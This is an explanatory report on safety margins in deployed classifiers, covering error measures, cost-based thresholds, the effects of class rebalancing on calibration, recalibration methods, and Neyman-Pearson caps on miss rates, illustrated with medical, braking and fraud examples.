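# Output filtering and safety margins in deployed classifiers

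## What is a deployed classifier, and where can safety be built into it?

A classifier assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as tumour or no tumour, pedestrian or no pedestrian. Most classifiers in use today come from machine learning, in which engineers fit the sorting rule to a large collection of examples that people have labelled, rather than writing it by hand. A classifier is deployed once a hospital, a car maker or a website acts on its results, and from then on its mistakes have consequences.

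A classifier's mistakes rarely do equal harm. A cancer missed on a scan can kill the patient, while a false alarm usually leads to another test. Designers can make a system err towards the milder mistake in several ways, but all of them have drawbacks, which may include more false alarms, delays, or a service that refuses people it should have helped.

### From an input to an action

ADNEX, a model for women awaiting surgery on an ovarian tumour, is the worked example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024). The model takes in data about one patient and returns a score, the estimated probability that the tumour is malignant. A threshold turns the score into a decision. The usually recommended threshold for ADNEX is 10%, so patients at or above it count as high risk and patients below it as low risk. The decision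 then leads to an action, which is advanced surgery for the high-risk group and a conservative operation for the rest.

The threshold is separate from the model. A hospital can lower it from 10% to 5% without retraining, and a patient with a score of 7% will then have a different operation. The model is also not much use unless its output is linked to an action. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, puts the question about this action first and explains that a tool without one is rarely ready for practice. *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (2024) points out that data collection, decision-making and the machinery that carries out the decision can each fail even when the classifier works as intended.

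### The basic error measures

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases are dangerous, meaning that they belong to the class the system is meant to catch. The classifier would catch 90% of them and let 95% of the harmless cases pass.

| | Dangerous cases | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier raises an alarm | 90 (caught) | 495 (false alarms) | 585 |
| Classifier lets the case pass | 10 (misses) | 9,405 (correctly passed) | 9,415 |
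| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A miss is a dangerous case that the system treats as safe, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it treats as dangerous. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the system catches (here, 90 of 100). Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it lets pass (9,405 of 9,900). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (90 of 585, or about 15%). The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous (1%). Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct (94.95%).

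Eleven of every thirteen alarms are therefore false, even though the classifier correctly classifies 95% of harmless cases. The harmless group is so large that 5% of it far outnumbers 90% of the dangerous group.

Now replace the classifier with a rule that calls every case safe. The rule misses all 100 dangerous cases and scores 99% accuracy, four points better than the classifier. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, get the same reversal from a nearly identical table with a sensitivity of 80%: 0.990 for the empty rule against 0.949 for the classifier. The formula explains it:

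accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

At a base rate of 1%, specificity counts 99 times as much as sensitivity toward accuracy. If the classifier in the table lost all of its sensitivity, its accuracy would drop by less than one percentage point.

Accuracy also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of criminal sentencing, where this would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally harmful. If the two errors are weighted differently, the ranking can flip. Suppose one miss does as much harm as *r* false alarms. The classifier in the table then does harm worth 10*r* + 495, and the always-safe rule does harm worth 100*r*. The classifier does less harm when *r* exceeds 5.5, and for most cancers *r* seems to be much higher than that.

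Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Baygin and colleagues hold sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 90% and vary only the mix of cases. Precision falls from 0.889 when half the cases are dangerous to 0.008 when one in a thousand is. A precision figure from one hospital is therefore a poor guide to precision at another, as the clinical guide *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* also notes. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which deals with tools for predicting violent re-arrest, uses a ratio to show how good a classifier must be for half its alarms to be right. The ratio is sensitivity divided by the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, and at a base rate of 1% it must reach 99. The classifier in the table has a ratio of 18 (90% over 5%). At the same sensitivity, it would have to cut its false alarms from 495 to 90 to reach 99.

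A threshold with a medical meaning, such as "operate at 10%", keeps that meaning only if the model is calibrated, which means that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the tumours to which a well-calibrated model gives a 10% chance of malignancy, about one in ten is malignant. A model can rank cases correctly and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. Measures that depend only on the order of the patients would stay the same, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold, however high her real risk. Poor calibration can also go unnoticed if only accuracy is measured. When Baygin and colleagues stretched and shrank one set of 5,000 predictions, all three versions had an accuracy of 0.769 at a threshold of 0.5, but the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was about 0.01 in one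 version and about 0.1 in the other two.

### Four strategies from engineering

Better training reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect" and that designers have to plan for this. Some errors occur because the input is ambiguous, as a distant object in fog is to any camera. Others occur because the system has learned to rely on the wrong features. For example, one classifier for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background.

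Engineers in older fields have long worked with faulty parts and uncertain loads. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the safety literature and sorts them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies these categories to machine learning, and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) works through them in cases ranging from surgical robots to loans.

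Both papers define safety as the reduction of risk and uncertainty about harmful events. Under risk, the probabilities of the outcomes are known, so one can calculate an expected loss. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if it is severe enough, so a wrong diagnosis is a safety matter but a dull news story at the top of a web portal is not. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training examples, which largely addresses risk but not the cases for which those examples are no guide.

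Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. An airship that carries no hydrogen needs no device to stop hydrogen from igniting. For classifiers, Varshney proposes models that people can read and inputs that have a causal link to the outcome. For example, in an IBM project to predict which employees would resign within six months, the team insisted on a model made of explicit rules. The rules showed that some of the predictive power came from contracts that required staff to stay for a fixed time after IBM bought their company, a pattern that would not hold in future. Inherently safe design remains the least developed of the strategies. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) judged the field far from inherently safe AI and turned to more modest techniques. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons from industrial and other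 disasters, finds that current AI research and development still neglects it.

Safety reserves are spare strength beyond the expected need, and are discussed separately below. Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it stops working, as a blown fuse does. A classifier can fail safely by declining a case and passing it to a person. In the IBM project, an employee in Australia with 17 years of service without a promotion resembled nobody else in the data, and the team sent such cases to manual inspection. Manual inspection takes too long when a decision is needed within milliseconds. For those decisions, Varshney and Alemzadeh see room only for mechanisms that bring the operation to an orderly stop, like the dead man's switch on a train.

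Procedural safeguards, such as audits, training and posted warnings, lie outside the core of the system. The two 2016 papers also include software interfaces that help non-specialists avoid mistakes when setting up a model, and open data that outsiders can examine. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), a later reworking of the scheme, classifies attackers under security, separately from design limitations. That distinction is hard to maintain for a classifier that screens requests to a chatbot, because many of the dangerous cases come from people trying to get past it.

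### How far the safety factor carries over

In structural engineering, a safety factor is a ratio. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of a bridge with a factor of 2, which by calculation can bear twice the greatest load it will carry in practice. A safety margin is the same idea in additive form, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft. The standard account is that these reserves compensate for higher loads or worse material than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error.

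Engineers can try to assign probabilities to loads and material properties, although they usually have little data on the extremes. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for possible errors in the theory behind it. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) therefore treat safety factors and probabilistic risk assessment as complements, with safety factors covering dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

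Varshney translates safety factors and safety margins into the mathematics of learning. Let θ stand for what the designers do not know, such as how future cases will differ from the training examples. Let R(h, θ) be the expected loss of a classifier h if θ is the truth, and R*(θ) the expected loss of the best classifier that could be built knowing θ. Applying a safety factor then corresponds to choosing h to keep the ratio R(h, θ) / R*(θ) small for the worst-case θ, while a safety margin uses the difference R(h, θ) − R*(θ) instead. Either way, the designers accept a somewhat worse result in the expected conditions in return for a tolerable one in the worst conditions they have considered.

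In deployed systems, the safety margin is often simply a gap on the score scale. For example, if designers expect harm to begin at a score of 0.5, they set the alarm at 0.4. (*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* instead uses "safety margin" to mean the difference between a model's performance in training and in the open world.) Like the extra steel in a bridge, the gap can guard against dangers whose probability is unknown. The comparison is weaker when it comes to how much protection a gap of a given size provides.

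Load has a physical unit, so "twice the load" means the same thing on every bridge, but lowering a threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 may cover a handful of extra cases in one classifier and thousands in another. Lowering an alarm threshold also brings false alarms that can do harm of their own, while extra steel makes a bridge heavier and more expensive but does not normally endanger the people on it. And a margin helps only with cases that score close to the threshold. A dangerous case of an unfamiliar kind may score 0.02, and a margin of 0.1 will not catch it. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich stresses that learning theory gives guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) warns that the error can be arbitrarily large when a system operates mostly on inputs that the training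 data covers poorly.

Bridge builders also have standards that specify which factor to use, and recommendations of a factor of 2 for tension go back to the 1860s. Classifier designers have few such standards. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) starts with a safety target for an aircraft emergency braking system and derives error requirements for the neural network that detects runway signs. Its authors knew of no earlier work that had done this systematically. They add that their requirements are too optimistic because the method does not yet account for false positives and false classifications in single images.

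### Four places to add a measure

Suppose a patient has an ADNEX score of 8% and the threshold is 10%, so she has the conservative operation. The hospital could change that by lowering the threshold to 5%, but more of the other women would then have needless operations. It could also keep the threshold and add a margin for uncertainty. If the model was trained on few similar patients and its estimate might be three points too low, the hospital would treat her 8% as 11%. Or it could have the system abstain on scores between, say, 5% and 15% and refer those patients to a specialist. After the decision, an output filter, which is a separate check on the result, can hold back a recommendation that contradicts another test.

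The threshold and the margin are safety reserves in the engineering sense, and abstention is a way to fail safely. An output filter is closest to a principle that Hansson lists separately, a chain of independent barriers in which each barrier still works if the one before it fails. His cautionary example is the *Titanic*, whose builders trusted the watertight compartments and provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

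Many of the safeguards designers add are themselves classifiers, with their own misses and false alarms. The National Academies describe a detector that checks whether a self-driving system is still in the conditions it was designed for, such as a freeway by day in good weather. If the detector relies on learned vision, it inherits the weaknesses of that method. Its designers have to choose an operating point (the sensitivity and specificity that result from a given threshold) at which it catches practically every departure from those conditions without raising too many false alarms.

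### Which output is the safe one?

To err on the safe side, designers have to know which side that is. For an automatic emergency brake, braking when in doubt is not always safe, because needless braking can also lead to crashes. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), stepped up an investigation of about 250,000 Daimler trucks that may brake for objects that are not there. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) records 347 reports, including 24 with a crash, 13 with an alleged injury and one with a fatality. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers a similar case involving about 295,000 Honda vehicles, with 475 reports and three crashes.

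These are reports of a possible defect, and they do not give a rate per mile. Daimler told the regulator that the vast majority of the false activations were very short and slowed the truck by five miles per hour, but a driver close behind may not have room even for that. In the truck case, a rival braking system on the same models and model years drew significantly fewer claims, which suggests that caution does not require all of the needless braking.

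Automatic braking can still be worthwhile despite these problems. It is standard on almost all new light vehicles in the United States, and the head of the regulator, NHTSA, credits it with preventing "countless crashes". In November 2026, NHTSA proposed a two-year delay to a stricter standard and asked the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The National Academies describe a middle course in which a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead slows down and moves closer so that its cameras get a better view.

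Which output is safe sometimes depends on whose harm counts. In Varshney and Alemzadeh's loan example, the applicant wants approval whatever the chances of repayment, the lender wants to approve only applicants who are likely to repay, and society wants the system to treat protected groups fairly, so a cautious refusal is safe only for the lender.

In surgery, both kinds of error harm patients, though different ones. A 10% threshold for ADNEX means that doctors accept up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. At 5% they accept up to 19, and at 40% at most three for every two on malignant tumours. Van Calster and colleagues report that the thresholds clinicians from different countries considered reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%.

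## How far should the threshold move towards the safe outcome?

Two clinicians may agree on what a model's probabilities mean, yet one would operate at a 5% risk of cancer and the other would wait for 40%, because they disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Once designers have put a number on that, they can find the threshold with a short calculation.

### From two costs to a threshold

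Let p be the calibrated probability that a case is dangerous, C_miss the harm done by a miss and C_FA the harm done by a false alarm. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Letting the case pass does harm only if the case is dangerous, so the expected harm is p × C_miss. Raising an alarm does harm only if the case is harmless, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_FA. The alarm is the better choice when

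(1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_miss

and solving for p gives

p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1/100, or 0.01. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1, and if both errors are equally bad, it is 0.5.

With a threshold of 0.01, the system treats a case as dangerous even when it is 99% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a large credit card payment, which a bank can rationally refuse even if it is most likely legitimate.

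Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, points out that the mainstream software libraries all use a default threshold of 0.5, which is right only if the two errors do equal harm. When the danger is rare, this default can hide a model's ability to tell cases apart. *Limited Predictability of Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage from Routine Pre-CT Clinical Variables* describes models that predict bleeding in the brain after older people fall. At a threshold of 0.5, the models trained without any rebalancing had a sensitivity of zero, because they classified every patient as having no bleed. Yet they could rank patients somewhat. Their AUC, the chance that a random patient with a bleed scores higher than a random patient without one, reached 0.679, while guessing would give 0.5. With a lower threshold, the models would have detected some of the bleeds.

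### When correct decisions also have a cost

A woman whose tumour is malignant still has to go through advanced surgery after a correct alarm, so "no cost for correct decisions" is a simplification. Elkan's general form uses a cost matrix with one entry for each combination of decision and truth:

| | Harmless case | Dangerous case |
|---|---|---|
| System lets the case pass | c00 | c01 (miss) |
| System raises an alarm | c10 (false alarm) | c11 |

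The same comparison of expected harms then gives the threshold

p* = (c10 − c00) / (c10 − c00 + c01 − c11)

The term c01 − c11 is the harm that an alarm prevents in a dangerous case, which may be much less than the harm of the disease. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a missed cancer 100, and a cancer that doctors find and treat 20. The threshold is then 1/81, or about 1.2%, instead of 1/101. If treatment made no difference, c01 and c11 would be equal and the threshold would rise to 1, so an alarm would be pointless unless the cancer were certain. Elkan therefore requires both kinds of error to do more harm than the correct decision for the same kind of case. If only one error meets this condition, the best policy is to give every case the same label.

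Costs also need to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises the matrix that comes with a public set of German loan applications, in which refusing a good customer costs 1 (the lost profit), approving a bad one costs 5, and both correct decisions cost 0. Refusing any applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. Setting both to 0 makes the cost of approving a good customer −1. The mistake does not change the threshold here, which is 1/6 either way, because the formula uses only the difference between the costs of refusing and approving each type of customer. But the bank would get wrong results when comparing one group of customers with another. And if it entered the same profit twice, as a gain from approving and a loss from refusing, its threshold would rise to 2/7.

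The entries can also differ from case to case. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a software tutorial on card fraud, assumes that a payment operator earns 2% on each legitimate payment, loses the full amount plus €20 on each fraud it accepts, and loses €10 when it refuses a legitimate payment. For a payment of *a* euros, the threshold is then

(10 + 0.02*a*) / (30 + 1.02*a*)

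The threshold for refusing a payment should be about a 33% chance of fraud for the smallest payments, 9% for €100 and 3% for €1,000. A single threshold can't work for every amount, because the operator should refuse a €1,000 payment with a 5% chance of fraud but accept a €100 payment with the same chance.

### A second setting for the 10,000 cases

Suppose the classifier from the earlier table, which screened 10,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous, now runs at a lower threshold. Its sensitivity rises from 90% to 98% and its specificity falls from 95% to 80%.

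| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases caught | 90 | 98 |
| Misses | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 495 | 1,980 |
| Accuracy | 94.95% | 80.18% |
| Precision | 15.4% | 4.7% |
| Total harm if a miss equals 100 false alarms | 1,495 | 2,180 |
| Total harm if a miss equals 500 false alarms | 5,495 | 2,980 |

The second setting avoids 8 misses and adds 1,485 false alarms, or about 186 for each miss avoided. It is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 186 times as bad as a false alarm. At a ratio of 100 the move does more harm than good, and at 500 it nearly halves the total harm. Accuracy drops by almost 15 points at either ratio, so it doesn't help in choosing a setting.

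Precision can also be misleading here. At the second setting, about one alarm in 21 is correct, but this average includes the 90 dangerous cases that the first setting already caught. The lower threshold changes the decision for 1,493 cases, and only 8 of them are dangerous, or one in 187. That is a risk of 0.54%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm is worthwhile only when the risk is above 0.99%, so the added alarms are not worthwhile on average. Some of the 1,493 cases will have a risk above 0.99%, so a setting between the two may be better than either.

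### Moving the threshold or changing the training

Designers can also build the cost ratio into training. They can weight the errors so that a missed dangerous example counts for, say, 99 times as much as a false alarm. They can also resample the training data, either by discarding harmless examples (undersampling) or by duplicating dangerous ones (oversampling). SMOTE, a popular variant of oversampling, creates artificial dangerous examples at random points between a real one and one of its nearest dangerous neighbours.

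Elkan proved that, for a learning method that decides at 0.5, the number of harmless training examples should be multiplied by C_FA / C_miss. If a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm, a set with 100 dangerous examples and 9,900 harmless ones should keep only 100 of the harmless ones. Many teams routinely make the two classes equal in size. By Elkan's formula, they are acting as if the ratio of harmless to dangerous cases were also the number of times a miss is worse than a false alarm. They therefore treat a miss as 99 times worse for a disease that affects 1% of patients and 4 times worse for one that affects 20%, even if the first is mild and the second is deadly.

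Rebalancing also distorts the probabilities. A model trained on equal numbers of positive and negative cases learns a base rate of 50%. If the true base rate is 1%, the odds it assigns are 99 times too high. A patient with a true risk of 1% gets a score of 50%, and a patient with a true risk of 10% gets 92%. The order of the patients need not change, but the scores overstate their risk.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumours, 20% of them malignant. They fitted logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to the original data and to three rebalanced versions. On the original data with a threshold of 0.5, the model caught only about 30% of the cancers, with a specificity of 96%. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of cancers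 in the training data, gave about the same result as rebalancing and keeping 0.5: in both cases sensitivity was around 70% and specificity around 75%. The AUC hardly varied, at 0.79 to 0.80. But the rebalanced models overestimated the odds of cancer by a factor of roughly 3.7 to 4.5, judging by the calibration intercepts. That is close to what the arithmetic predicts, since the training data had 4.2 benign tumours for every malignant one.

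Later work extends the result beyond logistic regression. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (2025) simulated a range of learning methods, and in every scenario the models without a correction were at least as well calibrated as those with one. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets with a total of 605,842 patients. The median change in AUC after resampling was a drop of 0.01 or less. Resampling also raised the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (coded 0 or 1), by 0.029 to 0.080. For one model of undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling left the AUC at 0.83 but raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. In one task, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling improved the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but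 the Brier score rose there too. Andersen and colleagues tested only resampling that made the classes equal in size, so a milder correction might do less damage.

The damage also depends on the type of model. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, for models that combine many decision trees. It rose from 0.052 without correction to 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. The worst result, an error of 0.395 on one dataset, arose mostly because undersampling had left only about 50 training examples. Weighting the errors raised calibration error only to 0.058, and Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the data. That may go too far, because Elkan's theorem treats weights and resampling as interchangeable, and duplicating examples did only slightly more damage than weighting (0.064).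 The small effect of weighting may have more to do with tree models, or with the datasets, in four of which harmless cases outnumbered dangerous ones by about three to one at most.

SMOTE owes some of its reputation to comparisons at the default threshold of 0.5. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) compared SMOTE with no resampling across pairings of dataset and learning method. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of pairings on a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity at the default threshold, but in 49.7% on AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. With two strong learning methods, tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE even on the first measure. Of the 71 empirical studies in their survey, only one had compared a new method with class weighting, and none had reported calibration.

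*Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) studies TabPFN, a pretrained model that takes in labelled examples along with each new case. Users don't retrain it for a new task, so there are no training errors to weight. Moving the threshold to the base rate raised the average of sensitivity and specificity from 0.710 to 0.793 across eleven datasets. Discarding harmless examples came close, at 0.779, and was slightly better for whichever class fared worse. Duplicating dangerous examples lowered the average to 0.621.

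Some evidence favours resampling. Musayev compared methods on 45 tasks by F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity. Tuning the threshold alone improved F1 by 0.059 on average, and SMOTE with a tuned threshold improved it by 0.076. Most of SMOTE's advantage came from small neural networks, which gained 0.170 with SMOTE and 0.035 from tuning alone, while logistic regression gained almost nothing from SMOTE. Thirty of the tasks used synthetic data, and F1 doesn't reflect any chosen cost ratio, so the result is weak evidence about harm. But it suggests that extra examples can help some models learn the rare class, which changing the threshold can't do. In an extreme case described by Elkan, a standard method for simplifying decision trees cuts the tree back until every case gets the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

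The threshold is also much easier to change later. If a hospital revises its cost ratio from 99 to 19, it only has to change the threshold from 0.01 to 0.05. If the ratio is built into the training, the hospital has to train and test a new model, or shift the threshold on scores that no longer match the real risks. Two hospitals with different priorities can share one calibrated model, and a payment operator can use a different threshold for every payment. For most purposes, it seems better to train on the data as they are and apply the costs afterwards, as Elkan recommended in 2001.

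### Repairing the probabilities

The cost-based threshold is reliable only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and those of modern neural networks are often wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had become worse even as the networks made fewer classification errors. Calibration varies among newer designs. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work that found vision transformers, a newer type of image model, better calibrated on familiar data than the older convolutional networks. Increasing a model's size does not by itself fix overconfidence. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun (2026) found it in all three families tested of models that answer questions about medical images, at sizes from 2 to 38 billion parameters.

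Recalibration corrects the scores after training, using labelled cases that the model has not seen. The most common methods work on the log-odds z = ln(p / (1 − p)), or on the raw score from which the model computes p. Temperature scaling divides z by a single number T, chosen to make the new probabilities fit the labelled cases as well as possible. If T is greater than 1, all probabilities move towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope a and a shift b, and replaces z with az + b. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that temperature scaling is the special case without the shift. With a positive slope, neither method changes the order of the cases. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, so it is more flexible but needs more data.

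Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested temperature scaling on six general-purpose language models that judged whether content was harmful. All six were overconfident, and fitting one temperature per model reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The scaling changed no decisions, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number never moves a case across 0.5. Decisions can change with a cost-based threshold. If the temperature is 2 and the model gives a case a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, scaling raises that chance to 4.3%. At a threshold of 0.01, the case would pass before scaling but set off an alarm afterwards. An overconfident model is thus most dangerous where safety requires a very low threshold, since many of its near-zero scores belong to cases with a real risk.

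Temperature scaling can't correct a model that is biased towards one class. In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content, and no temperature would have brought any of those scores below 0.5. Correcting such a bias requires shifting the scores, as does correcting the distortion from rebalancing, which makes the odds too high by a known factor. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* gives a direct correction for models trained on artificially balanced data, but Liu found that such a correction doesn't work for SMOTE, because the artificial examples also change the distribution of examples within the dangerous class. In Liu's experiments, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. However, the recalibrated model had an AUC of 0.848, compared with 0.850 for the model with neither SMOTE nor recalibration, so SMOTE had not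 improved the ranking.

Recalibration can also fail when conditions change. In tests on image models, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that it worked well on familiar and mildly corrupted images but sometimes made the probabilities worse on severely altered ones. The labelled cases used for recalibration should therefore come from where the system will operate. For example, *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* used outcomes from a second hospital to recalibrate a model that predicts how late stroke patients arrive, which improved its Brier score there from 0.180 to 0.123. The same kind of model trained without SMOTE scored 0.122 without recalibration.

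Calibration is hard to check at the low end of the scale, where cautious thresholds lie. Of 1,000 cases with a true risk of 1%, about 10 will be dangerous, but chance could easily produce anywhere from 4 to 16. A low average error doesn't establish good calibration in that range either. Among the five models in Hu's main ranking, the one with the lowest calibration error missed 54% of the harmful content.

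Instead of relying on the probabilities, designers can try many thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Probabl compared this direct search with the formula on the fraud data. A threshold of 0.19, the average of the formula's thresholds, earned €236,756 on the test payments, while the direct search chose 0.03 and earned €238,123. After recalibration, the formula's threshold earned €238,328. Separate thresholds for each payment earned €238,588, compared with €235,235 for the default of 0.5. The test data contained only 246 frauds, so the differences among the better methods could easily be chance. A direct search also needs many dangerous cases. In Musayev's study, tuning helped less once harmless cases outnumbered dangerous ones by more than 100 to 1, probably because too few dangerous cases remained to locate the best threshold.

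### When nobody agrees on the costs

Recalibration doesn't help designers decide how bad each kind of error is. People often disagree about this, for example about how many needless biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer. Designers can run a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation for a range of these ratios to see where the best choice changes.

For the 10,000 cases, the first setting is best at ratios between 5.5 and 186. Below that range, it is better to raise no alarms. The second setting is best between 186 and 3,960, and above that it is better to raise an alarm for every case. A committee whose members put the ratio at 20 and at 150 can therefore adopt the first setting without settling their disagreement. If their estimates are 100 and 500, they can't, but they can compare the harm from each wrong choice. Choosing the second setting when the true ratio is 100 does extra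 harm equal to 685 false alarms, while choosing the first when it is 500 does extra harm equal to 2,515 false alarms. Someone who considers both ratios equally likely should choose the second setting.

Net benefit, a measure for testing medical models that this report covers later, relies on the same link between threshold and cost ratio. Designers who can't agree even on a range for that ratio can cap the miss rate instead. The next section describes methods that do this with a statistical guarantee.

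These totals all count every false alarm as equally harmful. That may be roughly right for the first 495 but quite wrong for 1,980, if the same few specialists have to check them all and patients with real tumours wait longer as a result. A sensitivity analysis can account for this by assigning more harm to the later false alarms.

A single total also doesn't show who bears the harm. The move to the second setting helps 8 people with a dangerous condition and burdens 1,485 healthy ones. In the fraud example, the €10 for refusing a legitimate payment covers customer support and the chance that the customer leaves, both costs to the operator. The trouble of standing at a hotel desk with a card that doesn't work counts only if the customer then calls support or cancels the account. Counting that trouble as another €20 would raise the threshold for a €100 payment from 9% to 21%, and the operator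 would have to accept many payments that it now refuses. Whether to include the €20 depends on who chooses the costs, which a later section discusses.

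## How is a margin added for what the designers do not know?

At its second setting, the classifier in the earlier example missed 2 of 100 dangerous cases. The calculations used a miss rate of 2%, but 100 cases is a small sample. If the true miss rate were 5%, about 12% of such tests would still show two or fewer misses. So the system may well miss dangerous cases at more than twice the measured rate.

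This uncertainty is a separate reason for caution. The cost-based threshold accounts for a miss doing more harm than a false alarm, but a hospital that considered both errors equally bad would still not know its true miss rate. If designers raised the cost ratio from 99 to 200 to cover both concerns, nobody could tell how much to lower it when more test data reduced the uncertainty but left the harm of a miss unchanged.

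The true rate can differ from the measured one because the test sample was small or because future cases are unlike the test cases. Statistical methods can quantify the effect of a small sample exactly. They help much less with unfamiliar cases, so designers mostly use their judgement to choose a margin for those.

### Capping the miss rate

In Neyman-Pearson classification, the designers set the highest miss rate they will accept, say 5%, instead of specifying how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. They then look for the classifier with the fewest false alarms among those that stay within that limit. The idea comes from hypothesis testing, where statisticians have long limited one type of error and then minimised the other.

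If designers lower the threshold only until the classifier's observed miss rate on labelled dangerous cases falls to 5%, the true rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tested this method on 1,000 artificial datasets of 1,000 cases each, drawn from two overlapping bell curves whose true error rates could be calculated. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate of the more serious error below 5%. Averaging the error over five separate parts of the data did no better.

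Their alternative, the umbrella algorithm, works with any classifier that produces a score. The designers train the classifier and hold back *n* dangerous cases that it has not seen. They score these cases and sort them from lowest to highest. If they put the threshold at the lowest score, the classifier catches all the held-back cases. If they put it at the next score up, it misses one, and so on. Let α be the cap on the miss rate. For a threshold that misses *m* of the held-back cases, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds α is at most

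Σ C(*n*, *j*) α^*j* (1 − α)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = 0 to *m*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*. This is the probability of seeing *m* or fewer misses in *n* cases if the true miss rate were exactly α. The designers also choose δ, the risk they will accept of breaking the cap, and take the highest threshold for which the sum is no more than δ.

The most cautious threshold this method offers misses none of the held-back cases. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)^*n*, and the designers need

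*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

To claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of dangerous cases score below the threshold, designers need at least 59 held-back dangerous cases. If 5% really scored below the threshold, the chance that all 59 scored above it would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. With 58 cases, the chance would be 5.1%, which is too high. Lowering the limit from 5% to 1% raises the minimum to 299 cases, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. With fewer cases than the minimum, no threshold taken from the data can support the claim.

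Dangerous cases are often scarce. At a base rate of 1%, a hospital has to label about 5,900 cases to find 59 dangerous ones and about 29,900 to find 299. The published algorithm also uses half of the dangerous cases for training, which doubles these numbers. A weaker guarantee requires far fewer cases. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same algorithm and sets both the cap and the risk of breaking it at 10% by default, for which 22 dangerous cases are enough.

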